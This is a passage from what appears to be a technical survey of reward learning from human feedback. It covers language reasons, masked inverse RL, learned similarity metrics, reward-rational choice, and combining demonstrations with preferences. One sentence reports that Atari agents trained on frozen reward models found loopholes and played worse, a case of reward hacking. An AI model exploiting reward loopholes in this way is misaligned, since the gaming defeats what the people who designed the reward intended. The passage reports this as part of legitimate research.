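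| Reward model | Numbers, 2 tasks | Numbers, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per task, no reasons | 69% | 81% | 39% | 32% |
| Shared, no reasons | 71% | 86% | 42% | 71% |
| Shared, reasons as an extra training target | 71% | 85% | 55% | 89% |
| ReCouPLe | 88% | 88% | 85% | 99% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 72% | 82% | 68% | 99% |

With images, the separate reward models did worse than chance because they had learned colour instead of size. Sharing one model across all four tasks helped even without reasons, since colour no longer predicted the larger cube. With numerical inputs and four tasks, ReCouPLe beat the shared model by only two points. Reasons therefore help most when the rest of the data doesn't separate the features.

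The looser version lets the remainder differ between clips, as long as the reason explains more of the gap than the remainder does. It did better than the strict version when the reasons varied and the misleading feature was the background colour. In one such pushing task, it reached 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent for the strict version and 37 per cent for the shared model without reasons.

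Labellers wouldn't have to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, ReCouPLe's accuracy on the picking task was 78 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the separate model without reasons. It also transferred better to a new task, picking up and placing an object without a wall in the way, with accuracy rising from 55 to 66 per cent. But software produced all the labels and reasons, and in the cube tests the reason was always correct. People sometimes give a wrong or incomplete reason, and ReCouPLe would then train the reward on the wrong feature.

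### Demonstrations with an instruction

Language can also clarify a demonstration. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) studied a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, with each state described by nineteen numbers. If the demonstrated path curves away from the laptop and towards the person, the demonstrator could want to avoid the laptop, approach the person or follow a curved path. An instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" makes the reason clear.

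Masked IRL asks a language model which of the 19 numbers matter for the instruction. The answer is a mask, with m_j = 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't. The method then fits a reward that makes the demonstrated trajectories probable, and adds

masking loss = Σ_j (1 − m_j) × |r(state with number j changed at random) − r(state)|

This penalises the reward for changing when an irrelevant number changes. A simpler alternative, setting the irrelevant numbers to zero, did poorly with masks from a language model because one mistake removes useful information completely.

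The researchers simulated people who wanted the mug near to or far from certain objects, or held at a certain angle. Rewards trained with the same instructions but without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations, on average, to rank new trajectories as well as rewards trained with masks. On a real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers then used each learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories. The gap between the chosen trajectories and the best available ones was 45 per cent smaller with masks from the language model than without masks, and 59 per cent smaller with perfect masks.

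When instructions were vague, such as "Stay away", only 53 per cent of the numbers that the masks marked as relevant were relevant, compared with 79 per cent when the instruction was clear from the start. To clarify the vague instructions, another language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and guessed what the person meant. It included the right meaning in 76 per cent of cases, and this step raised the share of marked numbers that were relevant from 53 to 71 per cent.

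Masked IRL fits a reward, but the same idea could improve a measure of distance from reference behaviour. In the Hopper example, the instruction "stay upright" would remove speed from the distance calculation, so slow upright hopping would get a perfect closeness score.

### Teaching the measure of closeness

People can also teach a distance directly. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show someone three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. If the person pairs A with B and leaves out C, training reduces

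loss = max( d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0 ) + max( d(B, A) − d(B, C) + α, 0 )

where d is the squared distance between learned vectors and α is a margin. Suppose the person pairs fast upright hopping with slow upright hopping and leaves out fast leaning. With speed in metres per second, posture as before and α = 1, the first term is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 and the second is 0. Training therefore makes speed count for less or posture for more.

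Bobu and her co-authors used the learned vectors as inputs to a Bradley–Terry reward, so that one set of similarity answers could help learn rewards for people with different preferences. In a simulated arm task, 100 similarity answers were too few to help, but 1,000 produced more accurate rewards than any alternative tested. Vectors trained on ordinary preference questions often did worse than random vectors, probably because they encoded misleading features.

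Ten people, most with a technical background, then answered 100 similarity questions each. The resulting vectors predicted the relevant features with half the error of random vectors. The rewards built on them were also more accurate, though the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. They worked about as well for people whose answers were not used in training. But the researchers had told participants which two features mattered, and some participants still found it hard to weigh one against the other.

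Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, learn a distance from preferences instead. Their method, RAPL, works in three steps:

1. A person ranks three videos from best to worst.
2. An image encoder learns to place the second-best video closer to the best than the worst one is. The distance is optimal transport between the frames' vectors, and the loss has the Bradley–Terry form, much like POLAR's tuning loss.
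3. The encoder stays fixed, and the policy earns a reward for a low transport cost to a video of good behaviour.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together rather than one at a time. With 150 rankings by a simulated person, RAPL's policy succeeded in about 70 per cent of attempts, close to the result with the true reward. With only 25 rankings, it still succeeded in about 45 per cent. Policies trained with the same transport reward but other image encoders never got much above 10 per cent, which is strong evidence that the distance measure determines whether a reward based on similarity to reference behaviour works.

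A reward fitted directly to the 150 rankings also stayed near 10 per cent. Maps of what influenced this reward highlighted the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL's encoder focused on the objects and the goal. This comparison is less fair because RAPL also had ten expert videos to match.

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, tested RAPL on a real robot arm that had to lift a cup by its handle, pick up a bag of crisps without crushing it, and place a fork in a bowl. For each task, a person gave 20 preference rankings of videos of the robot's attempts. RAPL's reward then produced 200 more rankings. Training the policy on those by direct preference optimisation raised the share of acceptable behaviour, averaged over the tasks, from 27 to 67 per cent, the same as with 100 human rankings. When the extra rankings came from a reward fitted directly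 to the human rankings, the share stayed at 27 per cent with the same 20 human rankings and rose to 50 per cent with 60. Each task had only 15 test situations, so the exact figures are uncertain.

RAPL can't separate features that always occur together in the videos people rank. If every good video showed behaviour that was both fast and upright, the encoder could learn either feature. In the simulations, the researchers chose videos that covered the range from bad to good behaviour fairly evenly, which probably made such overlap less common.

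The learned distance also transferred to other robots. When RAPL's reward was learned from videos of one robot arm, a different arm trained on that reward pushed the objects together about as well as one trained on the true reward. In a simpler simulation, the encoder was trained on videos of a short stick pushing objects. Policies using this encoder succeeded about 60 per cent of the time with the short stick and about 80 per cent with a longer stick, which can hold the objects together more easily.

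## Which kinds of feedback each approach can use, and how they are combined

RAPL needs both rankings and a video to match, and many other methods also combine kinds of feedback. Supporters of each type of reward consider theirs more flexible. Those who favour rewards learned from preferences point out that almost any reaction to a robot implies that one behaviour was better than another. Supporters of similarity rewards reply that training can start from a single recording, without anyone staying to answer questions.

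### What each kind of reward can accept

| Feedback | What the person does | Reward fitted to rankings | Reward for closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of clips | Picks the better one | Fits them directly | Sorts winners from losers (SARA) or learns a distance (RAPL) |
| Unpaired good and bad clips | Marks each clip | Pairs every good clip with bad ones, or fits a classifier | Uses the good clips as a set |
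| Ratings | Gives each clip a number | Turns ratings into pairs | Gives better references more weight |
| One demonstration or video | Performs the task or finds a recording | Needs worse behaviour to compare it with | Uses it directly |
| Text | Writes a sentence | Needs a network that can judge clips against the text | Needs a network that compares text with video (RoboCLIP) |
| Correction | Pushes the robot or edits an answer | Ranks the corrected version above the original | Adds the corrected version as a reference |
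| Off switch | Stops the robot | Ranks stopping above continuing | Gains no example of success |

Most feedback can be used for either kind of reward after conversion, but each conversion adds an assumption. Turning 50 good and 50 bad clips into 2,500 pairs assumes that every good clip is better than every bad one. Turning a demonstration into pairs assumes that the demonstration is better than whatever the policy produced.

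New feedback is easier to add to a reward based on a fixed distance than to a fitted one. Storing another reference changes the distance reward at once, although extra references lowered scores for two of the four distance rewards that Dong and colleagues tested. A fitted reward has to be retrained, which makes the rewards it gave to earlier experience out of date. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, dealt with this by storing the agent's experience without rewards and computing them from the latest reward model.

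### Feedback as a choice

A common theory for all these kinds of feedback comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which people tend to choose options that stand for better behaviour. A developer has to specify the set of options, C, and a rule, ψ, that translates each option into a trajectory. The probability of choosing option c is then

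P(c | r) = exp[b · r(ψ(c))] / Σ exp[b · r(ψ(c′))], with the sum over every option c′ in C

The constant b measures how reliably the person chooses well. At b = 0 the choice is random, and as b grows the person almost always picks the best option. The options differ between kinds of feedback:

- **Comparison:** the two clips on the screen.
- **Demonstration:** every trajectory the person could have shown.
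- **Off switch:** pressing it or leaving it alone. Pressing stands for a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is, and leaving it alone stands for the one the robot was about to complete.
- **Praise or punishment:** praise stands for what the robot did, and punishment for what the person had expected it to do.
- **Instruction:** all the sentences the person could have said. Each stands for the trajectories that fit it, with their rewards averaged.

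The theory lets a robot infer more from feedback than its literal meaning. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative, because someone who presses the off switch has decided against giving the robot a gentle push.

The main risk is that the developer assumes the wrong set of options. The developer has to guess what else a demonstrator could have done, whereas the options in a comparison are known. Suppose a demonstrator can't make Hopper run fast by remote control. If the developer's set includes fast runs, the formula treats them as options the person rejected and lowers their reward.

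### One likelihood for comparisons and demonstrations

For a comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, with the gap in reward multiplied by b. For a demonstration, the sum covers all trajectories. Suppose Hopper has 100 possible gaits, one with a reward of 2 and the others with 0, and b is 1. A person comparing the best gait with another picks the best one 88 per cent of the time. A person giving a demonstration picks it only 7 per cent of the time, because the other 99 gaits share the rest of the probability. When the person chooses the best gait, a demonstration raises that gait's reward with a weight of 0.93, compared with 0.12 for a comparison. A demonstration therefore carries more information, provided the person could have shown the other gaits.

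If the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known, their probabilities multiply. Taking logarithms gives one objective for both kinds of data:

log-likelihood = Σ log σ( b_C [R(winner) − R(loser)] ) + Σ { b_D R(demonstration) − log Σ_ξ exp[b_D R(ξ)] }

The first sum covers the comparisons and the second covers the demonstrations, with ξ ranging over all possible trajectories. The constants b_C and b_D are separate so that judges can be modelled as more or less careful than demonstrators. Both kinds of data shape a single reward, whereas adding BLEU to a reward model's score, for example, combines two finished rewards.

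Jeon and colleagues tested combining demonstrations and comparisons on simulated maps where the reward depended on three colour features. At each of ten steps, software requested whichever type of feedback it estimated would rule out more possible rewards. Demonstrations were the better choice at first, and comparisons later, for fine adjustments. Using both led to better behaviour on new maps than demonstrations alone, and took fewer requests than comparisons alone. But the simulated person never made a mistake, and each demonstration counted as one request, although a real person usually takes much longer to give a demonstration than to make a comparison.

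### Demonstrations and preferences in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues had already combined demonstrations with pairwise comparisons in nine Atari games. Their agent first learned to copy an expert's recorded games. It then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons between clips of its own play, each about 1.7 seconds long. During this training, an extra loss pushed it to rate the expert's actions above the alternatives in the recorded situations. The demonstrations therefore guided the policy directly and, in the basic version, were not used to learn the reward. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and in most runs software made them using the game score, which the agent could not see.

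About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat plain copying in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations helped most in games where random play rarely finds anything useful. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from preferences alone made no progress, because all the clips they produced for comparison were equally bad. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons outscored one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. The researchers estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

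Another version also used the demonstrations to train the reward. Software paired clips of the agent's early play with clips from the expert and marked the expert's as better, which added 1,000 labels without human work. This raised scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. In Private Eye, adding preferences without these automatic labels had made the agent perform much worse than one that only copied the expert.

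### Learning the reward and the policy together

In Atari, most of the demonstrations' influence bypassed the reward. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, instead fit one reward to both kinds of data, in a method called AIHF (alignment with integrated human feedback). It maximises

w × average of log π_R(demonstration) + average of log σ( R(winner) − R(loser) )

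where π_R is the best policy for the reward R under a drift penalty, and w sets the weight of the demonstrations. Since π_R depends on R, the software alternates between two steps:

1. It trains the policy for a while on the current reward.
2. It adjusts the reward model to raise the score of a demonstration relative to the policy's own output, and the score of a preferred clip relative to the rejected one.

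The demonstration part works much like a discriminator. On average, it stops changing the reward once the policy's output matches the demonstrations. When its weight w is 0, only the usual preference reward remains.

On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, AIHF was trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 preferences. It clearly outperformed the standard sequence of copying the demonstrations, fitting a reward to the preferences and then training on that reward, though the results are averages over only three runs. The preference data came from poor and middling policies, while the demonstrations came from good ones. On HalfCheetah, the preferred clips had an average return of about 9,400 and the demonstrations about 11,600. The standard reward model therefore never trained on the best behaviour, which favours AIHF because its reward model also trains on the demonstrations.

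AIHF also did better than the standard sequence with language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues, who include several of AIHF's developers, report that its reward model averaged 72.6 per cent accuracy at picking the better of two responses on the RewardBench test, compared with 71.2 per cent for a model fitted to preferences alone. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 69 to 77 per cent, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 56.6 to 55.4 per cent. The demonstrations added a second large dataset, so part of the gain may come from having more data.

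### Similarity as a source of cheap labels

A similarity measure can also save people work by making most of the comparisons. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) do this with ROVED, a method presented in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*. As in RoboCLIP, a small network measures how well the robot's behaviour fits the task description, but it scores each camera image separately. ROVED labels the clip with the higher total score as preferred, then trains a separate reward model on these labels using the Bradley–Terry formula.

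Many of these labels are wrong, so ROVED filters them as RIME does. However, it sends some of the suspect pairs that RIME would ignore to an oracle, which can be a person or a large vision-language model. In the experiments, the oracle judged at most 32 of each new batch of 128 pairs. Its answers also trained two small layers on top of the similarity network. At the same time, these layers learned to predict the robot's action from two successive images.

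On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with about half as many oracle labels in most cases, and with 80 per cent fewer for opening a drawer. Policies trained directly on the similarity score had almost no success. When the similarity network was not adapted, success rose at first and then fell, because the network kept producing labels that didn't fit the policy's new behaviour. When Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as the oracle, ROVED halved the number of queries, which took about five seconds each. The saving in human time could be smaller than the saving in labels if the pairs that still need oracle labels are also the hardest for people to judge.

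### Progress and failed attempts

Robot laboratories collect many failed attempts, which are difficult to use as references. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. Given a video and an instruction, the model estimates how much of the task is done. In a successful recording, software labels the halfway frame with a progress of 0.5 and the last frame with 1. A failed attempt has no such obvious labels, since a robot may nearly finish and then drop the object.

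Comparisons avoid this problem because they need only an order. Software ranks a success above a failure at the same task, a video of the right task above one of a different task, and a normal video above one it has partly rewound, so no person has to label these pairs. The model, Robometer, learns progress and preferences together.

An ablation measured what the comparisons and the failures each added. "Progress" is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. "Ranking" measures how well the final scores order successful, middling and failed attempts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

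| Training | Simulation: progress | Simulation: ranking | New real scenes: progress | New real scenes: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same with failures added | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

A reward model trained only on successes tracks progress well in videos of successful attempts but often fails to recognise a bad attempt. Training on comparisons makes it better at recognising bad attempts, even without real failures in the data. In simulation, however, comparisons made the progress estimates less accurate until the researchers added failures.

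The better rankings also improved policies. On a real robot arm, online training with Robometer's reward raised a policy's success rate on one task from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent using a rival reward model. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. The rival model often assigned full reward when the arm picked up the wrong object.

### Using a reward or its labels again

Robometer worked without further training on robots absent from its training data, with both online and offline algorithms. A reward trained for a single task is usually harder to reuse. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful Atari runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes and played much worse than agents whose reward model kept receiving labels. A reward that works throughout one agent's training can fail for another that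 explores differently. A fixed distance doesn't go out of date like this, but it needs a new reference for each task.

ROVED reuses its adapted similarity network on a new task, rather than the finished reward. After learning to open a door, it needed at least 75 per cent fewer oracle labels than PEBBLE to learn to open a drawer. The reduction was similar for transfer between closing and opening a window, and the largest reduction was 90 per cent.

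The preference labels themselves can also move to a new task. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PEARL*, use a form of optimal transport that compares distances within each task, so clips from different tasks need no common measurements. If d_s and d_t are the distances between clips in the old and the new task, the software looks for the matching T that minimises

Σ |d_s(x_i, x_k) − d_t(y_j, y_l)|² T_ij T_kl

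The weight T_ij measures how strongly old clip x_i matches new clip y_j. Each pair of new clips gets a weighted combination of the labels of the old pairs it matches. Some of these transferred labels are wrong, so PEARL learns an average reward and an uncertainty for each step. Liu and colleagues report that PEARL did much better than earlier methods on simulated robot-arm tasks when human labels were scarce. The new task needs no labels of its own, but both tasks must have the same set of actions.

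You can't tell from distances alone which end of a task is the good one. Suppose three old clips show a drawer moved by 0, 1 and 2 centimetres, where further is better, and three new clips show the same. Matching them in order makes the distances between clips agree exactly, but so does matching them in reverse, which would reverse every label. Uneven spacing, such as 0, 1 and 3, rules out the reversed match. Modelling uncertainty may help with scattered errors, but probably not with a complete reversal.

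### When two sources do worse than one

All these combinations assume that the sources of feedback favour roughly the same behaviour. Suppose demonstrators wrote 45 short replies and 45 detailed ones, and nine of the ten comparisons favour the short reply. A model that first copies the demonstrations and then trains on the preference reward with β at 1 writes short replies 90 per cent of the time. If AIHF counts each demonstration and comparison equally, the share of short replies is (45 + 9)/100, or 54 per cent.

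Li and colleagues see this averaging as an advantage, because a small and noisy set of comparisons can't outweigh plentiful demonstrations. They are right if the nine-to-one result was luck. But if the developer collected the comparisons because the demonstrators wrote too much, the correction has little effect under AIHF. Counting every comparison nine times would raise the share of short replies to 70 per cent. The right weight depends on whose judgement the developer trusts, so it can't be determined from the data.

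In the Atari experiments, human labels sometimes conflicted with the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human labeller marked down clips in which the character died, although the game score doesn't penalise death. Agents trained on the human labels scored much lower than those trained on labels derived from the score, partly because of this difference and partly because the game is very sensitive to labelling errors. Someone who wanted the character to survive might have judged the agents differently.

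Weak demonstrations also caused problems. The expert played Enduro relatively badly, and adding those games to the preferences lowered the agent's score. In Breakout, the expert never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it. The automatic labels still ranked the expert's clips above the agent's, and these labels hurt performance. A lower b_D would reduce the influence of weak demonstrations in the joint likelihood, but their faults would still be modelled as random. If an expert always avoids the best strategy, each new recording repeats the same mistake but is treated as new evidence.
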